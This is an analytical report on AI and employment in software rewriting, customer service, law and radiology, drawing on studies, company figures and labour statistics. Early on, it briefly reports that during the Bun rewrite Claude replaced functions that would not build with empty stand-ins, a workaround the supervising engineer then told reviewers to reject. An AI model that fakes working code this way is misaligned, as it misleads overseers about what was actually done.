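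Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and had Claude write the rules down. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece, two others saw only the result and looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The first complete draft failed to compile, with about 16,000 errors, which Claude copies worked through as a queue. They then fixed failures until the program passed Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks.

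Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and changing the instructions. When Claude replaced functions that wouldn't build with empty stand-ins, Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject such workarounds. The finished version fixed 128 bugs in the old one and broke 19 things, as far as is known, that had worked before. The team has since fixed all 19. The 11-day count ends with the new code replacing the old in Bun's main copy. Eight weeks later, the team was still testing it before a full release.

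GitHub rewrote the program that runs Copilot's agent, moving it from TypeScript to Rust one component at a time while the rest of the team kept adding features. Stephen Toub, a senior Microsoft engineer, led the work and describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). No person read all of the new code. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the new program to other software, although headlines credited one engineer.

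| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot program |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig, now about 780,000 of Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| People | One engineer supervising | One engineer leading, with a team behind |
| Cost of AI | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |

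The GitHub bill doesn't include wages. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) adds roughly three weeks of Toub's time, but not the hours his colleagues spent.

Sumner and Toub each estimated what their own work would have taken without AI, and both work for companies that sell AI coding tools, Sumner for Anthropic and Toub for Microsoft. But large rewrites by hand are slow. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical project that is planned for nine months and takes 18 with luck, because the old program keeps changing while engineers copy it. Even if both estimates are several times too high, AI saved a great deal of work.

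### What the rewrites don't show about maintenance

Rewriting an existing program suits AI unusually well because the old program defines what the new one should do, and its tests show whether the new one works. Most software work starts without such a definition. When a customer reports that a page "feels slow", or two departments want a form to do different things, someone has to decide what a correct result would be before anyone can write the code. Bun and GitHub also had excellent tests and engineers who knew the code thoroughly, while an insurer with a 30-year-old claims system may have neither.

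Microsoft has published figures on more ordinary work by Copilot's agent, which it let contribute to the code underlying .NET, its platform for building software. That code runs to millions of lines. The agent opened 878 of the 6,181 pull requests in the period studied, about 14%. Its success rate was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's staff. The agent was already useful on a difficult codebase, but people also had to review its failures. The experiment began in May 2025, so the figures include agents much weaker than the ones that rewrote Bun. They also depend on which jobs people chose to give the agent.

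### The employment record

In the government's household survey, the number of programmers fell by more than a quarter between early 2023 and early 2025, while the number of developers hardly changed. The survey's estimates can swing widely for an occupation as small as programming, as they did for paralegals. The counts also depend on job titles. If a company starts calling its programmers software engineers, the number of programmers falls and the number of developers rises, although nobody has changed jobs. A quarter of all programmers is only about 2% of the number of developers, so even a large move between the two would barely show in the developers' total.

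Job postings fell much further than employment. The jobs site Indeed's index of US software postings more than doubled between February 2020 and early 2022, then fell to about a third below its February 2020 level by early 2025. New graduates were affected most. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, using 2023 data, put unemployment at 6.1% among recent computer science graduates and 7.5% among recent computer engineering graduates, both high compared with other degrees. Employment also fell among developers in their early twenties, according to payroll records.

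AI can't have started the fall in postings, which began months before ChatGPT came out. Three other explanations fit the timing better:

- **Over-hiring.** Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022, when people were living and shopping online. Some of the later fall simply reversed this.
- **Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023. Many software companies pay developers now for products that earn money years later, and higher rates make that less attractive.
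- **Tax rules.** From 2022, US companies had to spread the deduction for software development over five years instead of taking it at once. A company with $1 million in sales and $1 million in developers' pay made no profit, but could deduct only $100,000 of that pay in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States in July 2025.

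These explanations apply to programmers and developers alike, so they don't explain why employment fell so much more among programmers. AI might, since it is best at the work programmers do. But the number of programmers had been declining for years before language models, and the drop came when AI tools were still slowing down at least some experienced developers. Less experienced workers gained more from the early tools, which may have let companies manage with fewer of them. The figures to early 2025 aren't enough to tell whether AI caused the difference, and they don't measure the effect of the agents that carried out the 2026 rewrites.

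If the tax rule was a major cause of the slump in US developer hiring, hiring should have recovered after the rule changed in July 2025, other things being equal. But interest rates were changing and AI was improving over the same months, so neither a clear recovery nor a continued slump would be conclusive.

### Whether cheaper software creates enough work

Demand for software is likely to grow as prices fall, because companies always have more they would like to build. Sumner says that without the AI rewrite, the team would realistically have left Bun in Zig and kept fixing crashes, so the project took no work away from the three engineers who might have done it by hand. Engineer's Codex makes the same point about the small repairs and improvements that every company postpones, many of which AI makes worth doing.

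New projects don't necessarily create many hours of work for people, however. Three engineers working for a year do about 150 weeks of work, while Sumner's team reached a working version with one engineer in under two weeks. Even counting the weeks of testing and repair that followed, demand for projects like this would have to rise more than tenfold to employ as many people as doing them by hand. Most kinds of software work are harder to automate, so the average increase needed is much smaller.

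DeepTech深科技's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026) reports one estimate of the overall response, from an MIT study of 100,000 developers. The amount of code rose 17-fold, but the amount of software rose by only about 30%. By the earlier formula for paralegals, 30% more software keeps employment constant if AI cuts the labour in each piece of software by 23%.

With the 18% time saving among METR's returning developers, software output would have to grow only 22% to keep total developer hours the same, which is within that range. At the median speed reported in METR's May survey, output would have to triple if the speedup applied to all of a developer's work. It doesn't, because meetings, design and review take up much of the week. The 2025 trial also gives good reason to doubt such reports. Software output is also hard to measure, since 30% more programs could mean 30% more value to customers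 or many small tools that few people use.

Faster coding creates more code for people to review, which is protecting some jobs for now. That may not last. In the Bun rewrite, copies of Claude reviewed every line before any of it was accepted, and Sumner read only part of the code. If companies come to trust this arrangement for ordinary changes, faster coding will raise their output much more directly, and demand for software will have to grow faster to keep the same number of developers employed.

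## Customer service

Customer service has less room than software to grow as its costs fall, since few people contact their bank more often just because it answers faster. It is also the field where falling employment is easiest to see. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics data, that the number of US customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025. This was the largest loss among the 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed to AI.

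### How an AI system handles a request

Suppose a customer writes to a shop to say a parcel hasn't arrived. A language model reads the message and identifies the type of request, asking a question if the message is unclear. The software around the model checks who the customer is and fetches the order, the delivery record and the shop's refund rules. If the rules allow it, the system sends a replacement or refunds the payment. If the sum is above a set limit, or the customer disputes the delivery record or asks for a person, the system passes the conversation to a human agent, ideally with a summary.

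A chatbot without access to a customer's order can only quote the shop's help pages, so a person still has to issue the refund. Much of the time saved therefore comes from connecting the model to the company's own systems. At L'Oréal, advisers used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a single instruction, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). The AI still complements the adviser, who gives the instruction, but with the connection in place the company could let customers request the code themselves.

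Customer service suits automation partly because most requests are short and independent of one another, so a mistake with one customer doesn't affect the next conversation. Companies also keep transcripts or recordings of past conversations, from which a model can learn how agents solved each problem. From past login problems, for example, it can learn the most likely causes and the wording that kept customers calm.

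Results are also easy to measure. Managers already track how long each conversation takes, whether it solved the problem and how satisfied the customer was, so they can compare AI with people within weeks. These measures can mislead because a customer who gives up also produces a short conversation, so companies also have to check whether the same person comes back with the same problem.

Employers also have a strong financial motive to automate. According to the forum post *Where will call center workers go*, a call handled by a person costs $2 to $10, and one handled by an AI agent will cost pennies. Staff turnover adds to the cost of using people. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) cites industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year and that each departure costs the employer $10,000 to $20,000.

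### When AI only made suggestions

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 agents at a large American software company and its contractors, using records of 3 million chats. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses. The company gave 1,636 of them an assistant, running on an early GPT model, that suggested replies and links to technical documents. Customers never saw the suggestions, and agents could ignore them.

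The rollout took place mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Training sessions were small, so members of the same team got the assistant in different months. This let the researchers compare agents who had just received it with colleagues who were still waiting:

problems resolved per hour = month effect + agent effect + experience effect + β × AI

The variable AI equals 1 in months when the agent had the assistant and 0 otherwise. The month effect accounts for busy seasons, the agent effect for lasting differences between people, and the experience effect for time in the job. With these effects included, β, the estimated effect of the assistant, was 0.30 more problems resolved an hour. Without the agent and experience effects, the estimate was 0.47, partly because the agents who received the assistant were already resolving more problems than those who never received it.

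| Measure | Average before the assistant | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Customer satisfaction | 80 | almost none |

Managers decided which agents got the AI tool first, so the comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The 22 agents whom the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot had gains of a similar size.

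With the assistant, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't, but those who had worked at the company for over a year gained nothing. The company had trained the model partly on its best agents' chats, so newcomers probably received advice that the best agents already knew. The best agents resolved a slightly smaller share of problems and had slightly lower customer satisfaction, perhaps because the suggestions distracted them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

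An agent who resolves 15% more problems an hour spends 13% less time on each. By the formula used earlier for paralegals, the company would need 15% more problems to keep all its agents busy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on hiring or wages, and they warned that employers might respond by hiring more novices or by building systems that replace agents. They measured the 15% gain with an assistant from 2020 whose suggestions agents followed only 38% of the time. If L'Oréal's 64% cut in handling time applied to all of its cases, the company would need nearly three times as many cases to keep its agents busy.

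### Klarna since 2024

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, went further and let AI answer customers directly. Klarna (2024) announced in February that its assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. The company said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents, customers now solved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

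Dividing 2.3 million conversations by 700 agents gives each agent about 3,300 a month, or roughly 20 per working hour. The agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study averaged 2.4 an hour. Klarna's agents may have chatted with several customers at once, but most of the questions must have been simple. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, gave "Hey, did I pay Klarna?" as a typical example.

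AI can therefore handle two-thirds of the chats while doing much less than two-thirds of the work. Suppose a company gets 80 simple questions that take four minutes each and 20 difficult ones that take 30 minutes each. If AI answers every simple question, it handles 80% of the contacts but saves only about 35% of the agents' time.

Klarna began hiring people again in May 2025. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that customers had complained about generic answers and an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, has since said that the company focused too much on cost. Some of the new agents are Klarna customers who choose their own hours. The company now presents human help as a "VIP experience".

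Klarna kept automating after it returned to hiring. In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Yet Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Active users grew by 32% over that year, so spending per user fell by about 10%. The spending category includes more than customer service, and the $60 million is Klarna's own estimate, but growth can raise a company's support costs even while AI takes over much of the work.

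In May 2026 WhiteSight's *Klarna Strategy Playbook 2026* (2026) put the assistant's share of customer service chats at 80%. Fortune (2026) reported that Klarna's total workforce has shrunk from 7,000 to 3,000, and that Siemiatkowski expects it to fall below 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because roughly 20% of employees leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, its workforce would fall below 2,000 in about two years. To reach that level in four years, it would have to replace about half of those who leave.

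Those headcounts leave out most of the people whose work the assistant took over, because they worked for outsourcing companies. According to Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski says the outsourcers moved the agents to other clients, so nobody lost a job. However, the same outlet had reported in 2025 that Klarna laid off workers. Even if Siemiatkowski is right, an outsourcer with less work from Klarna needs fewer recruits, and neither company's layoffs include that drop in hiring.

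### Salesforce and the outsourcers

Fortune (2026) has covered cuts in support jobs at American employers, including the software company Salesforce. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had stopped replacing support engineers who left and had moved hundreds of people into other roles. Salesforce sells these agents, so it benefits from attributing the whole cut to them.

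The large outsourcing companies are looking for similar savings. TP, one of the largest, wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has said AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*.

### Fewer jobs in the United States and worldwide

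The newest US count of customer service representatives is 2,595,750, for 2025. Simple AI's *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early* credits the figure to CMP Research, but it is probably the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own count for May 2025. The reported loss of 130,180 jobs implies a count of 2,725,930 a year earlier, so the decline was 4.8%.

Simple AI, which sells AI for call centres, compares the count with the Bureau's projection for 2034, but the projection also includes self-employed people, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable. The change over time is more informative. In one year, the occupation lost nearly as many jobs as the Bureau expects it to lose by 2035 (141,800, or 5%).

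Call-centre employment has also fallen outside the United States. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, found in October 2026 that the number of call-centre workers worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier at each of the latest eight quarter-ends, but at none of the 62 before them, going back to 2009. The declines began in high-income countries and have deepened, and the latest was the steepest.

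Revelio Labs also compared employment in call centres with employment in other office work. In middle-income countries, the two grew together until ChatGPT appeared. After that, call-centre employment stalled or declined while other office employment kept growing. A general slump in office work is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from other changes specific to call centres, such as customers doing more for themselves on websites and apps.

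Only 10.8% of call centre workers in these countries who change jobs go into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

### Growth in the Philippines

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would leave customer support "totally gone". Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts this forecast with continued growth in the Philippines. The country's contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of 3.7%, to reach 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). These figures include back-office work such as processing claims, so not all of the new workers deal with customers.

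The Philippines gained fewer jobs than the United States lost. The two countries' combined total fell 1.6%, from about 4.35 million jobs to 4.28 million, although the periods and job categories don't match exactly. Worldwide employment can therefore shrink while Philippine employment grows.

Some of the American work probably moved to the Philippines. Even if every new Philippine job had replaced one in the United States, that would explain only 60,000 of the 130,180 lost jobs. Moves to India, Latin America and elsewhere could account for more, so the remaining 70,000 were not necessarily all lost to automation.

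AI may itself be encouraging offshoring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the assistant improved agents' written English, especially outside the United States. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that employers can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. An American company could use AI to answer half of its calls and to help cheaper agents abroad answer the rest, which would eliminate the American jobs while the offshore centre grew.

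More customers can also support employment, as Klarna's costs suggest. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports that economists have turned to the Jevons paradox, a 19th-century idea that making something cheaper to use increases the total amount people use. But customers usually pay nothing to contact a company, so a fall in the company's costs doesn't make contact cheaper for them. For the paradox to apply, companies would have to spend the savings on better service, such as longer opening hours or more languages, or cut product prices to attract more buyers.

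Employers can also cut some jobs and add others at the same time. TP was looking for savings from AI when it opened its 29th Philippine site in October 2026, creating more than 1,000 jobs (Macayan, 2026, *TP opens 29th Philippine site in Pasay, adding 1,000+ jobs*). Employment growth doesn't show what would have happened without AI, and the Philippine industry has lowered its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers across all outsourced services to at most 2.14 million. The Straits Times calls the change partly a correction of overambitious plans, since the old target needed growth of 9.6% a year and the new one needs about 4%. Proposed American limits on offshoring may also discourage clients from expanding there, with or without AI.

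### A slow decline for such high exposure

Customer service representatives have an observed exposure of about 70%. If AI did 70% of their work and the number of requests stayed the same, the United States would need about 780,000 of them instead of 2.6 million. Their employment fell 4.8% in the year to May 2025, and at that rate it would take until about 2050 to fall that far. Worldwide employment has fallen more slowly, by roughly 2% a year since its 2023 peak.

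The 70% is a generous benchmark because observed exposure does not measure the share of work that AI does. Many employers haven't connected AI to their account systems, and the requests left after AI handles the easy ones take agents longer. But AI is improving quickly at longer and less routine work, so today's division between easy and difficult requests may not last.

Employment contracts and layoffs do little to limit the pace. With 60% of contact-centre agents leaving each year, employers can cut staff by 4.8% a year by leaving one vacancy in 12 unfilled. If they left one in four unfilled, employment would fall by 15% a year and be 70% lower in a little over seven years, without a single layoff. As with paralegals, fewer people would leave if openings became scarce, and turnover is probably lower outside contact centres, so shrinking at that rate would require more unfilled vacancies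 or some dismissals.

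## Law

Theoretical exposure in legal occupations is 89%, about the same as in office work, because most legal work is reading and writing, but observed exposure is only 20%. Legal employment in the United States has kept growing, while the number of customer service representatives has fallen.

### Lawyers, paralegals and legal secretaries

Legal secretaries format and file documents, keep calendars and handle correspondence. Paralegals do more of the research and drafting, under a lawyer's supervision. In general, only a licensed lawyer may advise clients or argue for them in court.

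| Task | Lawyers | Paralegals | Legal secretaries | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Mostly juniors | Often | Rarely | Fully answers about half of hard test questions |
| Reviewing documents | Decide what matters | Sort and summarise | File and index | Sorts and summarises large files |
| Drafting | Arguments, contracts | First drafts, affidavits | Letters, standard forms | Writes usable first drafts |
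| Advising clients | Yes | Not on their own | No | Answers questions, but holds no licence |
| Appearing in court | Yes | Help to prepare | Schedule and file | Helps to prepare |

Senior lawyers who spend less time on research can spend more time with clients and in hearings. Paralegals, secretaries and junior lawyers have much less client and hearing work to move to.

### Trials with law students

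Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026). Vincent AI looks up legal sources before it answers, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, works through a problem before it responds. Each of the 127 students did two tasks with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI, and graders marked the work blind. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* lists the six tasks, which are typical of a lawyer's first two years: a client email, a legal memo, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion, a persuasive letter and an analysis of a complaint. The table gives results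 from the paper's 2025 working version, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025).

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved (five of six tasks) | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Improvement in quality (up to four of six tasks) | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Hallucinations in all the work submitted | 3 | 11 |

Students using Vincent AI fabricated about as much material as students without AI. Neither tool improved students' work on the nondisclosure agreement, the only transactional task.

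The published version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. A 37% time saving lets someone do 59% more of the same work, so the larger gains presumably include better quality. An employer deciding how many people it needs would care mostly about the time saved. The assignments were also short and self-contained, the tools were from 2024, and the students had no client.

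A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota tested how using AI affects people's later work. About 100 students summarised a legal rule from five sources, and half of the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the AI group's work was 50% to 70% better and took less time. Those students also did better on the next task, when nobody could use AI. At the end, all the students had 20 minutes to revise a memo with Gemini. As with the customer service agents, the best performers gained least. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse.

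### Tests of AI working alone

In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared four AI products with lawyers on 210 legal research questions. The AI products' answers were about 80% accurate and the lawyers' answers were 71% accurate, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question, while the AI products took seconds or minutes. The lawyers did better in roughly a third of the question categories, especially where they had to reconcile conflicting precedents.

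Newer tests are harder and give no credit for an incomplete answer. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), practising lawyers wrote questions like those junior lawyers and paralegals research, each with a list of points a correct answer must include. In November the best model got every point right on 56% of questions. Questions that required reconciling several authorities were the hardest type overall, and every model did worse on them than on the rest.

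Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) uses 120 longer assignments from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms. The best model met 96.3% of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 27% of the assignments. The two figures are consistent, since a model that met each of 35 independent requirements 96.3% of the time would meet all of them 27% of the time (0.963³⁵). It would miss an average of 1.3 requirements per assignment. A lawyer could fix these quickly, but would have to read the whole document to find them.

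No lawyers took either of the 2026 tests, so nobody knows how often a junior associate would get everything right. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best AI score on an earlier version of the Harvey test rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October. All three authors work for a company that makes legal benchmarks, but it did not make this one.

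### Invented citations and the cost of checking

A language model can cite a court case that doesn't exist, with a plausible name, court and year. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such errors. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it had 712 decisions in December 2025. By early May 2026, it had 1,398. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reported that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters by that autumn.

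Of the 50 most recent cases in Charlotin's database in May, 28 involved people representing themselves, who mostly got a warning. Eighteen involved lawyers, and half of those cases carried financial penalties, from $1,000 to $17,200. The largest penalty was in Alabama, where the state's supreme court also restricted the lawyer's filings and referred the matter to the bar. Three of the lawyers had used specialist legal tools, one CoCounsel and two LexisNexis products. In a New York case, a federal judge ended the lawsuit as a sanction and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

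More court cases over fake citations don't necessarily mean that AI is getting worse, since more people use it and judges now look for fakes. The evidence on error rates is mixed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations and the GPT-4o models of mid-2024 invented 1.23%, but that the rate rose again in later models. GPT-5.1, the newest model that *Commit or Abstain?* mentions in this comparison, is now several generations old.

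Current models do much better when they can look things up. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law in November. With a search tool, the 13 proprietary models invented almost no statute sections, while some small models that rarely searched invented about a fifth of theirs. American case law is far larger and messier, so these rates may not apply to it.

Search doesn't prevent subtler errors. In a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), specialist research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. A tool can cite a real case for a claim it doesn't support. Software can confirm that the case exists, but a lawyer usually has to read it to know whether it supports the argument. The best systems probably now rarely invent cases, but there is no comparable evidence that they rarely misread them.

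Even a low error rate leaves a lot of checking. If 1.23% of citations are false, a brief with 30 citations has a 31% chance of containing at least one, and the lawyer has to check all 30 to find it. At five minutes each, checking takes two and a half hours, which is half the time saved if AI cuts the writing from ten hours to five.

### How many lawyers use AI

Most figures on lawyers' use of AI come from companies that sell to lawyers. Even the North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) summarises surveys by the vendors Clio, Thomson Reuters and 8am. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of the more than 1,300 legal professionals 8am surveyed in autumn 2025 used generative AI for work, more than double the share a year earlier.

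Surveys by the legal press give similar figures, though Law360's owner, LexisNexis, and Bloomberg Law both sell legal research tools. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reported that 70% of law firm lawyers used AI at least weekly, and the share using it three or more times a week had risen from 27% to 47% in a year. In Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), more than 700 lawyers said AI was common but had not transformed their productivity.

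Among 41 large firms that Zhang and colleagues could match to financial data, those rated highest for AI integration earned $1.30 million per lawyer, while those rated lowest earned $1.61 million. Some clients forbid their lawyers to use AI on confidential matters, and these restrictions may be more common in the high-value work that expensive firms do.

### Licences, liability and hourly billing

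Licensing rules stop a software company from offering legal representation, though the boundary is in dispute. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) examines chatbots that cross it, and the insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI over AI doing legal work. The rules don't stop people from representing themselves.

For nearly two decades, between 9.5% and 12.1% of non-prisoner federal civil cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Zhang and colleagues. They compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, assuming that prisoners had less access to chatbots, and estimated a rise of 6.6 percentage points relative to those petitions. The rise was largest in cases where people have to write their own complaint, such as civil rights suits. Cohen-Sasson (2026) estimated in *The New Pro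 Se* that about 14% of such complaints showed signs of AI drafting, after subtracting the share that the same test flagged before generative AI.

The increase hasn't obviously taken work from lawyers. Between 2022 and 2025, self-represented cases in these courts rose from 22,234 to 41,377, while cases with lawyers on both sides rose from 169,308 to 205,232. Some people who sue with a chatbot's help would otherwise not have sued, and the companies they sue usually have to hire a lawyer.

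Personal liability keeps a lawyer involved in every matter. The D.C. Bar advises that the lawyer remains responsible for checking the final work, however it was produced. In Delaware, a judge found that three lawyers, including a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute, had broken conduct rules over false citations, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Liability protects the job of the person who signs more than the jobs of the people who prepare the draft, because one lawyer could check AI's work instead of a junior's.

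Hourly billing weakens the incentive to save time. Suppose a firm charges $600 an hour for a ten-hour contract. If AI cuts the work to seven hours, the bill falls from $6,000 to $4,200, and the firm would have to charge about $857 an hour to make up the difference. In 2025 revenue at the 100 largest US firms grew by 13% and their rates by about 9%, while billable hours barely changed at the 50 firms with data, Zhang and colleagues report. AI need not be the reason, because a firm's average rate can rise without any change in its prices. If a firm bills 100 routine hours at $600 and 100 complex hours at $1,200, its average rate is $900. If half of the routine work moves to a cheaper firm, the average rises to $1,000.

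Clients could also use AI to do the work themselves. The share of privately employed lawyers who work outside law firms, mostly in companies' legal departments, rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019, but was only 29.0% in 2024. Industries that adopted AI faster didn't hire more in-house lawyers or paralegals. For now, clients seem to be moving routine work to cheaper law firms, as they were doing before ChatGPT.

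### Electronic document review

Software has already taken over much of a large legal task, finding the relevant documents that each side in an American lawsuit must hand over. Junior lawyers and paralegals used to read through boxes of paper to find them, but much of the search shifted to software as records moved to email. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from the labels and ranks the rest. People then read the highest-ranked documents and check a sample of the others. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack reported in 2011 that this required people to read only about 2% of the documents on average, and a federal judge in New York approved the method in 2012.

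Legal employment still grew. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 188,000 paralegal jobs in 2000, 256,000 in 2010 and 376,200 in 2024. From 2010 to 2019, the number of lawyers employed by law firms grew by about 1.6% a year, and the number employed elsewhere grew by 5.5%. Searching became cheaper, but the volume of email grew enormously and paralegals had other tasks to move to.

Employment of legal secretaries did worse, falling from about 275,000 jobs in 2006 to fewer than 200,000 now, as lawyers have come to type and file their own documents. Language models can help with research, drafting and summarising as well as document review, so they leave paralegals fewer tasks to move to than document review software did.

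### Employment and graduate hiring to 2026

US legal employment grew by 7.6% in the five years to May 2026, but the number of lawyers at law firms has grown less. The trends and deviations that Zhang and colleagues report imply that law firms employed only about 0.6% more non-partner lawyers in 2024 than in 2021, and about 1% fewer than in 2023. The survey is too small to measure changes of that size reliably, and firms had hired unusually many lawyers during the 2021 deal boom.

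The small fall in the number of full-time paralegals since 2022 is also within normal survey variation. The steep fall in British paralegal vacancies is a clearer sign of weaker entry-level hiring, though AI is not necessarily the cause. In Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026), both junior and senior lawyers thought AI could replace work that juniors usually do.

Graduate hiring has so far shown no such decline. The National Association for Law Placement reported that about 93% of the class of 2024 had jobs ten months after graduating, a record. But large US firms choose most of their recruits about two years before the recruits start work, so they picked many of that class before ChatGPT existed. The students they recruited in 2026 will mostly graduate in 2028, and the first national employment figures for them will come out in 2029.

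## Medicine

Doctors, like lawyers, have to sign for much of their work, but they also examine and treat people in person. Theoretical exposure is lower for healthcare practitioners than for legal occupations. AI has spread at very different speeds across medical tasks. Hospitals have had software that reads scans for about a decade, yet the United States has more radiologists than before. Software that writes up doctors' visits spread in about three years. AI began issuing prescriptions only in 2026, in Utah, and doctors checked every one at first.

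### Radiologists since 2016

At a 2016 conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. According to The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Gans, one of the economists behind the O-ring argument, was there and distinguishes Hinton's prediction about software from his advice about training.

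The prediction about software was partly right. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most detect a particular condition or measure a particular organ, so a hospital would need many of them to cover the scans one radiologist reads in a day.

The advice to stop training radiologists would have done harm. If hospitals had stopped admitting trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have run out by about 2022, because a radiology residency often takes five or six years. Instead, the number of active US radiologists grew by about 10% in ten years, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 vacancies,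 about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

Demand for scans explains much of this. Radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, as the population aged and, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, AI tools made imaging cheaper and faster. By the formula used earlier for paralegals, that increase would keep employment level even if AI had cut the labour per case by 20%.

An AI tool at the Mayo Clinic saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), but kidney measurements are a small part of the work. A co-founder of Rad AI says its software, which drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, saves close to an hour a shift. That is about 10% of a ten-hour shift, and about 11% more scans would take up the time saved.

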